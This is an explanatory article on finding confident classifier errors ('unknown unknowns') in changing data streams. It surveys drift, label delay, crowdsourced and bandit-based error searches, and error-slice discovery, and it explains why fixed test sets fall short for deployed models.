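# Finding Unknown Unknowns in Changing Data Streams: Why Fixed Test Sets Fall Short for Deployed Predictive Models

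## Confident errors, test sets and data streams

A predictive model takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a card payment, and returns a label ("will repay", "fraud"), usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An unknown unknown is a wrong prediction that the model makes with confidence above a chosen threshold. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applied the phrase, best known from former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, to the errors of predictive models. Most methods for finding such errors search a fixed set of cases gathered once. A deployed model instead works on a data stream, an ordered sequence of inputs that does not end. Both the inputs and the correct labels can change, so new confident errors can appear after the search is over.

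### Known and unknown unknowns

The usual illustration comes from Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Suppose a model is trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. It can also use nose shape, whiskers and eye shape, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so it may learn to use only colour. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Because it would make the same mistake on white dogs in general, they form a blind spot, a region of the input space where unknown unknowns cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors from a biased training set usually cluster in this way, and their search method depends on that assumption.

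A known unknown is also a wrong prediction, but the model makes it with low confidence. For example, the model might label a dark brown dog, whose colour falls between the two training groups, as "cat" with a score of 0.55. The threshold that separates the two kinds of error is a choice, so a mistake at 0.85 is an unknown unknown if the threshold is 0.8 and a known unknown if it is 0.9.

Known unknowns are fairly easy to find by sorting cases by confidence and sending the lowest-scoring ones to an oracle, a person or process that supplies the true label at a cost. Much of active learning, the study of which cases are worth labelling, works this way. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) point out in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* that a person checks a photo when the system is unsure whether it shows a cat, but nobody checks when the system is certain. For finding confident errors,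 the procedure therefore selects cases from "exactly where we don't want to look", in the words of Attenberg and colleagues. Among cases that score 0.99, the score does not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

More labels do not necessarily help. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which the data lie along a line in four groups, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases from left to right. The learner has to place one boundary, with negatives to the left and positives to the right. Its small random starting sample will probably come entirely from the two big groups, so its first boundary lands near the middle, in the third group. From then on it asks for labels only in that group, where it is unsure. The second group is positive, but the learner treats all of it as negative and never asks about it. Even with infinitely many labels, it misclassifies 5%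 of cases, although another boundary would misclassify only 2.5%.

Dasgupta also describes algorithms that avoid this problem. They keep every boundary that is consistent with the labels so far, and request labels for points where those boundaries disagree. This helps someone who is still training a model, but Lakkaraju and colleagues study a harder case, in which the model is finished and the searcher sees only its predicted labels and confidence scores.

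The obvious alternative is to check cases at random, but this takes a lot of work. Attenberg and colleagues consider a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech on behalf of advertisers. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and that the classifier is right on 95% of pages of either kind. It then misses one hateful page in 20, so a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms. That estimate includes misses at any level of confidence, so confident misses can only be rarer.

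### What a fixed test set can cover

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a sample of labelled cases kept out of training. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, they contain no white dogs either, and the model's measured accuracy will be excellent. Aroyo and Paritosh add that many evaluation sets consist mostly of easy items, such as photos whose subject anyone can identify.

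Nothing has to change in the world for this to go wrong. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, divide the situations a model meets into discrete states and ask what share B of deployment cases fall in states with fewer than some minimum number of examples in the available data. Overall accuracy is then

accuracy = (1 − B) × (accuracy on well-covered states) + B × (accuracy on the rest).

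With B at 10%, a model that scores 98% on the well-covered states and 60% on the others has an overall accuracy of 94.2%, which looks acceptable. Pal and colleagues put B at about 95% for both wearable-sensor data and hospital admissions, with a minimum of five examples per state. That estimate calls for some caution because it depends heavily on how finely one divides the states, and the hospital data consisted of 275 admissions sorted by diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to have few examples. A model can also do well on states it has rarely seen, but the formula still holds.

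In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use "unknown unknowns" in a related sense, to mean kinds of failure that testing has not yet found, whatever the system's confidence. Their procedure runs an AI system on one sampled task after another, records the failures, and keeps an upper bound on the probability that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. They prove that this probability never rises as testing continues, and that it shrinks towards zero if the system has only countably many possible outputs.

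The proof requires the distribution of deployment tasks to stay fixed. Li and colleagues let the test tasks come from a different distribution, but their target distribution is still fixed. Under that condition, each failure found leaves fewer to find, and no new ones are added. If the distribution changes, a failure that was too rare to matter can become common, and the probability of encountering a failure not seen before can rise again.

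### How a data stream changes

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define a data stream as an infinite sequence of pairs, each made of an input X and its label Y. The pair at time t comes from a joint distribution P_t(X, Y), which factors as

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(Y | X).

P_t(X) describes which inputs arrive and how often. P_t(Y | X) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. It is a probability because two applicants with identical forms may still behave differently.

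In covariate shift, P_t(X) changes and P_t(Y | X) stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of customers whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' strategies do not. In concept shift, P_t(Y | X) changes. After a sharp rise in interest rates, for instance, borrowers with the same income and debts as those who repaid reliably last year may start to default.

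Covariate shift and concept shift can both produce unknown unknowns. A model that is not retrained computes its label and confidence score from X alone, so its output for a given input stays the same under either shift. Covariate shift can send many more inputs into an existing blind spot, as when a dog-and-cat classifier is used in a country where white dogs are popular. Concept shift can make a correct, confident prediction wrong, and the model will keep returning it with the same confidence.

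A novel class is a category of input that was absent from the training data. For example, a model trained to sort suspicious payments into "stolen card" and "hijacked account" might receive a case of fraud involving fake merchants. An ordinary classifier has to assign such a case to one of the classes it knows (*Resilience to the Flowing Unknown*, 2024), and it may do so with high confidence (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, Komorniczak (2026) treats the arrival of a novel class as a special case of drift, because it changes the input distribution, P(X), even before anyone has labelled the new cases.

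The field's terminology is inconsistent, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes a table of the competing names. Covariate shift is also called "virtual drift" and concept shift is also called "real drift", while "concept drift" can mean either concept shift or any change in P_t(X, Y).

Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. An abrupt change replaces one distribution with another at once. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a policy change that sets off a wave of new fraud tactics overnight. In a gradual change, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the stream draws more and more from the new one. The introduction of chips in credit cards, an example from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), fits this description because the chips alter which frauds are possible and customers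 receive them at different times. That paper calls the example incremental drift, but other authors reserve that term for a single distribution that shifts continuously, as when fraudsters adjust their technique a little every month. A recurring change goes away and comes back, like the fraud patterns of Black Friday, which a test set collected between March and September would miss.

### Label delay

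Checking whether a prediction was correct requires the true label, which often arrives late on a stream. The time between a prediction and the arrival of its label is called the label delay.

In lending, for example, *Credit Scores* (2024) defines default as being at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next eight quarters, and says this is the outcome conventional credit scores aim to predict. The international bank rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also use a 90-day mark. If a lender approves a loan in January 2026 and the borrower misses the June payment and every one after it, the lender can record a default in September, eight months after the model predicted repayment. If the borrower pays on time, the lender has to wait until January 2028 to rule out a default. For recent loans, then, the only final labels are defaults, and an error rate computed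 from those labels alone would be badly off.

*PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit-default datasets, simulates this delay. Applications arrive one at a time, and the outcomes of the L most recent ones are not yet known, so the model can learn only from older cases. PaMIR puts the applications in random order, so the simulation includes the delay but not the changes over time that a real lender also faces.

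How long labels take to arrive depends on the field. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical outcomes. The two fraud figures differ at least partly because the shorter one is based on the assumption that customers who have not complained within a few days have no fraud to report, while the longer one includes the time needed for disputes and investigations to finish. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes, so the wait for those has an upper limit.

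Sometimes the label never arrives. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) lists indefinite delay separately from immediate labels and finite delays. If the hate-speech classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, the firm will probably never hear about it. A lender also doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

### Has the data changed, has the error risen, and where are the confident errors?

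People who monitor deployed models tend to conflate these questions, but each question requires different evidence. Here, f(X) is the model's label, s(X) is its confidence score and c is the confidence threshold.

The data has changed if P_t(X, Y) has changed. Without labels, an operator can compare only recent inputs with older ones, which can detect a change in P_t(X) but not in P_t(Y | X). *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice in using a change in P(X) as a stand-in for a change in P(Y | X).

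A model's risk is its expected loss, which for a classifier is usually the error rate P_t(f(X) ≠ Y). Risk does not always rise when the data changes. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that tests comparing inputs also raise alarms over benign shifts, which do not harm the model's performance. Risk can also rise when the inputs look the same as before. Solozobov took 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, altered outcomes but not inputs, and ran four monitors that use no labels. Their readings did not change at all. This was certain in advance, because the monitors depend only on the inputs and the model's outputs, and the experiment changed neither. Any monitor with that restriction will miss a change that affects only the outcomes.

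Searching for unknown unknowns means finding where f(X) ≠ Y and s(X) > c both hold. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) discusses drift localization, which means finding the part of the data space that has changed. The model may handle that part well, and it may be confidently wrong in a part that has not changed for years.

A steady error rate does not rule out a new blind spot. Suppose a lender's model decides 10,000 applications a month and gets 5% of them wrong, or 500. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 22 from month to month. Then 40 of the 10,000 applications start to come from a new kind of borrower, and the model is confidently wrong about 30 of those, or 75%. The expected number of errors rises from 500 to only 528, which is hard to tell from an ordinary bad month.

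## How unknown unknowns are found in a fixed set

Random checks find few confident errors, so researchers have looked for better ways to choose which cases to check. The earliest method paid people to think of cases that a model would get wrong. Later methods search a collection automatically and send selected cases to an oracle for labeling. The most recent ones look for error-prone subgroups in data that already has labels.

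### Paying people to fool the model

Attenberg and colleagues described their system, Beat the Machine, in 2011 and again in a 2015 journal article. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted web addresses they expected a classifier to get wrong. One classifier screened pages for hate speech and another for adult content. A worker earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Trusted human judges supplied the correct answers.

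The researchers revised the payment scheme several times. At first workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid a bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents at 100% confidence.

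For comparison, the researchers divided the range of confidence scores into equal bins and had people check the same number of random pages from each. This finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more low-confidence pages. For hate speech, 9% of the sampled pages were errors, compared with 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the sample were pages that the classifier had labeled with low confidence.

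These percentages cover only the pages workers submitted. Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so they may have tried and dropped many pages for each one they submitted. The 27% is therefore not the error rate among all the pages they tried.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers had found isolated oddities or systematic failures. They trained a second model on the workers' finds to distinguish offensive pages the classifier had missed from harmless pages it had flagged. The second model did well on finds it had not seen in training, so the errors must have followed patterns. It did badly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on that sample did badly on the workers' finds, so the two procedures had found different kinds of error.

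Beat the Machine lets workers submit pages from anywhere on the web, including kinds that nobody has collected, so it does not strictly search a fixed set. But it relies on people to find or invent suitable cases, which is easier for web pages than for medical scans.

### Splitting the collection and learning where to look

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people the simpler job of labeling cases that an algorithm picks from a collection. The user first chooses a confidence threshold and a critical class, meaning a label that can have serious consequences if assigned wrongly. The search set is every case that the model assigned to that class with confidence above the threshold, which was 0.65 in the experiments.

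Each query to the oracle has a utility:

u(x) = [1 if the true label of x is not the critical class, otherwise 0] − γ × cost(x)

The cost lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight. The experiments used γ = 0.2 and gave every image a cost of 1, so labeling an image added 0.8 to the utility if the model's prediction was wrong and −0.2 if it was correct. For text, the cost rose with the number of words the oracle had to read. The aim is to maximize total utility within a label budget, which was 20% of the search set.

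The algorithm begins by dividing the search set into partitions whose members have similar features and similar confidence scores. It starts from a long list of candidate patterns, each a short combination of conditions such as "contains 'funny' and does not contain 'boring'". Every pattern q gets a weight:

g(q) = λ₁ × (feature distances within the pattern) − λ₂ × (feature distances to other patterns) + λ₃ × (confidence distances within the pattern) − λ₄ × (confidence distances to other patterns) + λ₅ × (number of conditions)

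A low weight means the pattern is compact, distinct from the others and easy to describe. The ideal partition covers every case at the lowest total weight. Finding it exactly is impractical for a large collection, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the pattern that covers the most remaining cases per unit of weight. A case that fits several patterns goes to the one with the nearest centre.

What remains is to decide which partition to query. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide his plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that he has hardly tried. Here each partition is a machine. The algorithm queries one random case from every partition, and after that it always picks the partition i with the highest value of

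ū_t(i) + √(2 log N_t / N_t(i)).

The first term is the weighted average utility of past queries in partition i. The second is a bonus for partitions that the algorithm has rarely queried. Here N_t(i) is the total weight of the past queries in partition i, and N_t is the sum of these totals over all partitions.

The weights are needed because standard bandit methods assume that a machine's payout rate stays the same. In this search each queried case leaves the partition, so every error found leaves one fewer to find. The algorithm therefore discounts older results. If n_i(t) is the number of cases left in partition i after t queries, then at step t a result from an earlier step j has the weight

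ϑ = n_i(t) / n_i(j).

If 80 cases were left in a partition after an early query and 40 are left now, the early result counts for half. If the algorithm has not queried the partition since, the result keeps its full weight. That makes sense only while the partition gains no new cases, and a stream would add some.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

| Data | Bias in the training data | Critical class |
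|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Some subgroups of negative sentences removed | Positive |
| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences about films | Subgroups removed in the same way | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Electronics reviews only, while the search covered book reviews | Positive |
| 25,000 photos of cats and dogs | Only black dogs, and only cats that were not black | Cat |

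To test whether the errors were concentrated in a few partitions, they measured the entropy of the errors' distribution across partitions, which is lower when the errors are more concentrated. It was 32% to 37% lower than when they randomly shuffled the same cases among partitions of the same sizes.

They judged the bandit by how far its total utility fell short of a policy that always queried the best partition. The bandit came closest to that policy on three of the datasets. On the Amazon reviews, an existing method called discounted UCB ("upper confidence bound") did slightly better. Discounted UCB shrinks past results from every partition by a constant factor at each step, and its performance depends on the user's choice of that factor. The complete method also beat random querying, querying the least confident predictions and querying the cases least like the training data. In the photo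 experiment, it queried a partition of white chihuahuas until none were left and often returned to brown dogs. It queried white cats less because the training data had included them and the model made few mistakes on them.

Three of the four tests favor the method because the researchers made the blind spots by deleting whole subgroups from the training data, which almost guarantees that the errors will cluster. The fourth test, on Amazon reviews, is closer to practice, and the complete method still beat the simple alternatives. The method also assumes that the available features distinguish different kinds of error. If nothing in the data separates white dogs from white cats, finding one misclassified dog does not help to find the next, and the search does no better than chance.

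### What counts as a useful find

In the utility function above, the tenth misclassified white chihuahua is worth as much as the first error of a completely different kind. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this encourages a search to keep going back to the same place. It also gives no credit for showing how far a blind spot extends, and it values an error in a rare type of case as highly as one in a common type. They propose to score the set of errors found, S, as a whole:

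U = Σ_x c(x) × max_{q in S} sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every case x in the search set, c(x) is the model's confidence, and sim is a similarity that equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as cases get farther apart. Each error the search finds "covers" the cases around it. A second error right beside it adds almost nothing to the sum, and an error in a crowded region adds more than an error in an empty region.

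This utility has diminishing returns, so a given new error adds less the more errors a search has already found. If the locations of all the errors were known, picking the most valuable one each time would therefore guarantee a score within a constant factor of the best possible. In a real search these locations are unknown, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates how likely each case is to be an error, starting from the model's confidence and updating on the results from the same cluster. It then queries the case with the highest expected gain in coverage.

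On their own reconstructions of the four datasets, the coverage search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit and reached 48% to 74% of the score of a search that knew where the errors were. The comparison favours the coverage search, because it was built to maximise this score and the bandit was not. The first five errors that the bandit found among the photos were mostly similar-looking tabby cats near a cage, while the coverage search found a more varied set. Lakkaraju and colleagues had themselves suggested that a type of error could lose value once the engineers know about it.

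Maurer and Bennette (2018) raise a more basic problem in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. If a model's confidence scores are accurate, 35% of its predictions at 0.65 confidence are wrong, so finding some of those errors only confirms what the scores already implied. They also found that simply querying the least confident predictions gives a higher coverage score than Bansal and Weld's algorithm on all four datasets. This happens, they argue, because coverage rewards errors near confident predictions, even when the model was not very confident about the errors themselves, and low-confidence errors are easy to find in large numbers.

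Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite result. The two papers used different sample sizes and image classifiers, which may explain the disagreement. In Maurer and Bennette's own utility, an error made with confidence c earns a reward of log(1/(1 − c)), which is about 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 4.6 at 0.99. The utility then subtracts the average distance from the test cases to the nearest error found, so a more varied set of errors still tends to score higher.

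Maurer and Bennette also introduced a measure that takes this criticism into account, the standardized discovery ratio. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, define it as

ratio = (errors found) / (sum of 1 − confidence over the queried cases)

Fifty queries at a confidence of 0.8 should produce ten errors if the scores are accurate, so a search that finds ten has a ratio of 1. The researchers compared several searches on photos of pets, shoes and faces, after adjusting each classifier's scores to match its accuracy on a validation set (labelled cases kept apart from the training data). On the pets and the shoes, the bandit and the coverage search had ratios of about 1. On the faces, where the researchers had turned the test photos grey, the ratios were nearly 2, but random querying did about as well. All the searches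 also spread their queries about equally widely, so these tests did not support Bansal and Weld's worry that the bandit would get stuck in one place.

Another search did much better. The researchers measured how much they had to alter each photo's pixels before the classifier changed its answer, then queried the photos that needed unusually little alteration for their confidence score. On the pet photos, this search had found four times as many errors as the scores implied after 20 queries, and still more than twice as many after 50. The classifier's scores were close to accurate across the pet photos as a whole, so scores can be right on average while the model is overconfident about cases that a search can identify. The method requires running the model many times on altered versions of each photo, whereas the bandit needs only the original predictions.

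These results make the early successes harder to interpret. With a threshold as low as 0.65, the model's scores already predict many of the errors that a search counts as unknown unknowns. A higher threshold reduces this problem but leaves fewer errors to find. The standardized discovery ratio avoids the problem by comparing the number of errors found with the number the scores predict, although a high ratio could also come from scores that are too high everywhere.

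### Giving people more help

The automatic searches can only return cases that are already in the collection. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) combine these searches with paying people to invent new cases. Their method first approximates the model's confident predictions with short rules. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad". A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the worker reports an error. Otherwise the worker tries to make it negative while still fitting the rule, for example by writing "the best part was leaving early", and rejects the task if this isn't possible.

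A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next, using the results so far to estimate how likely each rule is to yield an error. In tests on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, the method achieved 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% more utility than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit. Picking rules at random worked about as well as letting the algorithm choose them. Showing workers a rule made a large difference, except on the film reviews, where the rules described the model poorly. Both existing and rewritten reviews yielded many errors. An invented review shows that the model has a weakness, but not how often customers write anything like it.

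Rewriting is much harder with photos. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, instead compare how people and the model interpret the same photos. They trained a classifier on photos of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photos that also included airplanes, giraffes and clocks. The classifier had no labels for the added classes, and it classified one airplane as a bird with 0.999 confidence.

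For each test photo that the classifier labels with a confidence of at least 0.65, the method ranks the other photos by similarity in two ways, once using the classifier's internal features and once using the nouns in short descriptions written by five people. If the two rankings differ greatly, the classifier is probably responding to something that people would not consider important. The method adds the 100 photos whose rankings differ most to the training data, with labels taken from the human descriptions, then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

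Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.82 by the tenth round. When the researchers added only photos from the three missing classes, it reached 0.83 by the fifth round, but this requires already knowing which classes are missing. The classifier's confidence in its remaining mistakes also fell. At the start, its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.785 on the missing classes and 0.678 on the others. After several rounds this difference had disappeared, and many of the remaining errors had become known unknowns, which are easier to catch.

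Han and colleagues' method also found more unknown unknowns than either the bandit or the coverage search. But the coverage search was better for retraining up to about 500 added photos, because its finds were spread more evenly over the missing classes. The comparison also leaves out the work of writing descriptions, because the experiment used captions from an existing dataset. With 1,000 test photos and five descriptions each, people would have to write about 5,000 descriptions before the method could choose its first 100 photos. The bandit and the coverage search need a human answer only for the cases they query.

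### Finding error-prone subgroups in labelled data

More recent work mostly drops the oracle and starts from a fully labelled validation set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines the general task as finding a subgroup of this set on which a trained model's average loss exceeds its overall loss by more than a chosen margin, and whose members have enough in common for a person to make sense of them. The training data is unsuitable because a large model may fit it almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

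Yu and colleagues' own method gives each validation case a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ_i w_i × loss_i + λ × Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij,

where q_ij is 1 if case j is among the nearest neighbours of case i and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours cases that the model gets badly wrong, and the second favours cases that lie close together. A cap on the total weight keeps the subgroup small. On a benchmark with known error-prone subgroups, 47% to 61% of the ten cases that the method ranked highest belonged to the right subgroup, depending on the type of error. The next-best method managed 36% to 53%.

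Unlike the search for unknown unknowns, this task includes subgroups where the loss is high because the model is unsure and often mistaken, as well as subgroups where it is confidently wrong. Someone looking for blind spots would have to check the confidence scores too, or run the method only on confident predictions.

Some methods group the errors first and then look for a description of each group. They usually work in an embedding space, where each image is a list of numbers and similar images lie close together. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) point out that the resulting groups can be hard to interpret, and give "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example of a description one such method produced. Their system, HiBug2, starts with the descriptions instead. A GPT model lists attributes that might cause errors, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness.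 The model then tags every validation image, and HiBug2 measures the accuracy for every combination of tags up to a chosen length.

The number of combinations grows quickly, but adding a condition never makes a subgroup larger. So once a combination matches fewer than ten images, HiBug2 can skip every longer combination that includes it. Together with faster counting, this made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination of four attributes.

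HiBug2 reports a subgroup if the model's accuracy on it is more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, it reported 1,086 subgroups, including white teddy bears that the classifier took for polar bears. Many of these subgroups must overlap, and some are probably accidents. The classifier was right 78% of the time on a separate test set, and at that accuracy about one in twenty subgroups of ten images would fall that far short by chance. Still, the subgroups were useful for choosing new training data. Adding 500 images selected from the worst subgroups raised accuracy from 0.780 to 0.839, compared with 0.817 for 500 random images.

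HiBug2's descriptions come from a separate model, so they may not reflect why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses this by using concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts that people can understand and then compute the label from those concepts alone. The method takes the validation cases that the model got wrong and changes one predicted concept at a time to see which concepts affect the label most. It then groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which cases belong to it.

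One of the datasets used to test CB-SLICE contains land birds and water birds, and in most of its training photos the background matches the type of bird. The model still got about 80% of land birds on water right, so a watery background doesn't fully explain why it labelled some land birds as water birds. CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", which applies almost only to water birds in that dataset. The combination of size and background explains those errors better than the background alone.

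Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known error-prone subgroups, with the model trained in two ways. Between 78% and 100% of the ten most typical cases in its groups belonged to the right subgroup. It beat HiBug2 and the other methods in every comparison except one, where it roughly matched the best of them. However, it works only with concept bottleneck models, which need training data labelled with the concepts. If size is not among the concepts, for example, CB-SLICE cannot name it as a cause.

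All three methods also need labelled examples of the errors they are supposed to find. CB-SLICE groups only errors that occur in the validation set, and HiBug2 ignores any combination of tags with fewer than ten images. HiBug2 tries to address this limit by predicting error-prone subgroups that the validation set does not reveal. One technique replaces a tag in a known error-prone subgroup with a similar tag. The other uses a GPT model to predict, from the list of attributes, which combinations are likely to cause errors.

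Performance on the predicted subgroups was 7.6% to 18.4% below the overall level for image classification, and 18.0% to 64.6% below it for detecting objects in street scenes. Measuring those drops required labelled images from the predicted subgroups. Both techniques recombine tags already on the list, so they cannot predict errors on kinds of images the list has no tags for.

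## Which assumptions fail when the data keep changing

Researchers built these searches for a collection that stays the same while someone examines it. Bansal and Weld set out the conditions most plainly: a fixed set of confident predictions, a maximum number of queries, and an oracle that answers each query before the algorithm picks the next. Together with the design of Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit, this comes to five assumptions:

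- The collection contains every kind of error worth finding.
- The partition of the collection stays meaningful.
- Labels arrive at once.
- The searcher has one budget and spends it once.
- A region's error rate changes only when the searcher removes cases from it.

For a folder of pet photos these are mostly reasonable. On a stream, all of them can fail.

### Kinds of error that the collection lacks

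Suppose that some kind of input makes up a share p of the stream, and that a searcher collects n cases at random. The collection contains none of that kind with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If a kind of input makes up 0.1% of the stream, a collection of 2,000 cases has about a 13.5% chance of containing none of it. When that happens, no search of the collection can find the model's errors on that kind of input, whatever its algorithm or budget. Reducing the risk to 5% takes about 3,000 cases. If the share is only 0.01%, the risk with 2,000 cases is 82%. A stream can also contain many rare kinds. If there are 100 of them at 0.1% each, a collection of 2,000 will lack 13 or 14 on average.

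A single example may not be enough either. If a type of example makes up 0.1% of the data, a collection of 2,000 contains two on average. HiBug2 skips any combination of tags with fewer than ten images, and the chance that such a collection would contain at least ten is about 1 in 20,000.

All of this assumes that the stream does not change. If a kind of input did not exist when the searcher gathered the collection, its share was zero, and the formula gives a probability of 1 of missing it for any n. A bank's payment records from before the first fake-merchant fraud contain no examples of it, and adding more records from the same years would not help.

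It is possible to estimate how much a sample misses, but only for the source it came from. Pal and colleagues describe Good–Turing estimation, which takes the number of states that occur exactly once in the sample and divides it by n. If 40 states occur once among 2,000 cases, about 2% of future inputs should belong to states that the sample lacks. The estimate requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and Pal and colleagues recommend their measure as a check before deployment, with separate monitoring for later shifts. (Their own figure of 95% came from a simpler calculation that used the sample's frequencies directly, which gives absent states a probability of zero.)

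When the test tasks differ from the tasks in deployment, Li and colleagues' method works only if the tester knows the ratio of each task's frequency in deployment to its frequency in testing, and this ratio has an upper limit. A tester who deliberately oversamples certain tasks can meet that condition, but it fails when a new kind of task appears in deployment, because the task's frequency in testing was zero and the ratio is infinite. Li and colleagues add that deciding when to stop testing would be "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one run to the next, since past runs would provide no information about the next one.

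### Partitions that no longer fit

The bandit's patterns cover every case in the search set, but they may not cover cases that arrive later. A case that fits no pattern belongs to no partition, so the bandit cannot query it.

New data may also fit an old pattern only superficially, which is harder to notice. Suppose a lender has a partition of 200 salaried applicants with no missed payments, and the model is right about all of them. Then 20 applicants with forged payslips arrive who fit the same pattern, and the model is confidently wrong about every one. The partition's error rate is now 20 out of 220, or about 9%, so the bandit will tend to query a partition where 15% of the predictions are wrong instead. Another feature, such as the employer's name, might separate the forgers from the rest, but the algorithm draws its partitions before the first query and never redraws them.

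Retraining causes a similar problem. The search set and its partitions both depend on the model's confidence scores. A retrained model gives different scores, so the old partitions are based on a model no longer in use.

Bansal and Weld's coverage search has a similar problem because it treats the search set as a sample of the inputs that users will submit. The search scores an error higher if many cases in the set lie near it. If users later submit many inputs from a region where the set has few cases, an error found there still scores very low, even though it now affects many people.

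### Labels that arrive late

Both the bandit and the coverage search use the answer to each query to choose the next one. This works when labels arrive quickly, such as when a person can recognize a dog in a photo within seconds. But nobody can tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. If every label took 30 days to arrive, 500 queries made one after another would take 41 years.

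In practice the searcher would have to send queries in batches, so no answer could affect the other choices in its batch. As the batches get larger, the search becomes more like a sampling plan fixed in advance, and it benefits less from learning where to look, which was the reason for using a bandit.

The other option is to search only among cases whose outcomes are known. For a lender that counts defaults over eight quarters, those are loans at least two years old. The search then works as designed, but it finds the errors that the model would make on people who applied at least two years ago. Adding newer loans would distort the results, because their only final labels so far are defaults, and any partition with many newer loans would look worse than it is.

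### One budget

Lakkaraju and colleagues set their label budget at 20% of the total, but a stream has no total, so the budget has to become a rate. A lender with 10,000 confident approvals a month would need 2,000 labels a month, or 24,000 a year, for as long as the model is in use.

An end date also changes what is worth querying. With ten queries left, a searcher does best to use them in the partition that has yielded the most so far, because there is no time left to use what the others would reveal. If the search never ends, information about a neglected partition can guide many later queries, but it also goes out of date.

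An audit before launch with no search afterwards resembles explore-then-commit, a policy that tries each of K slot machines the same number of times and then always plays the one that paid best. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove that one change in the payouts can make this policy fall short of a perfectly informed player's earnings by at least a fraction 1 − 1/K. With ten machines, that is 90%. In their example, the best machine stops paying as soon as the trial period ends, and one that had paid nothing starts to pay every time. This is a worst-case result, so it tells us little about the average shortfall, but fraudsters who learn which payments a bank checks do have a reason to switch to ones it doesn't.

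### Error rates that change on their own

In bandit research, a machine is "rested" if its payout changes only when someone plays it, and "restless" if its payout changes with time whether or not anyone plays it (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020, *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*). The partitions in a fixed set are rested because only a query can change what they contain, but on a stream they are also restless because their contents change with time.

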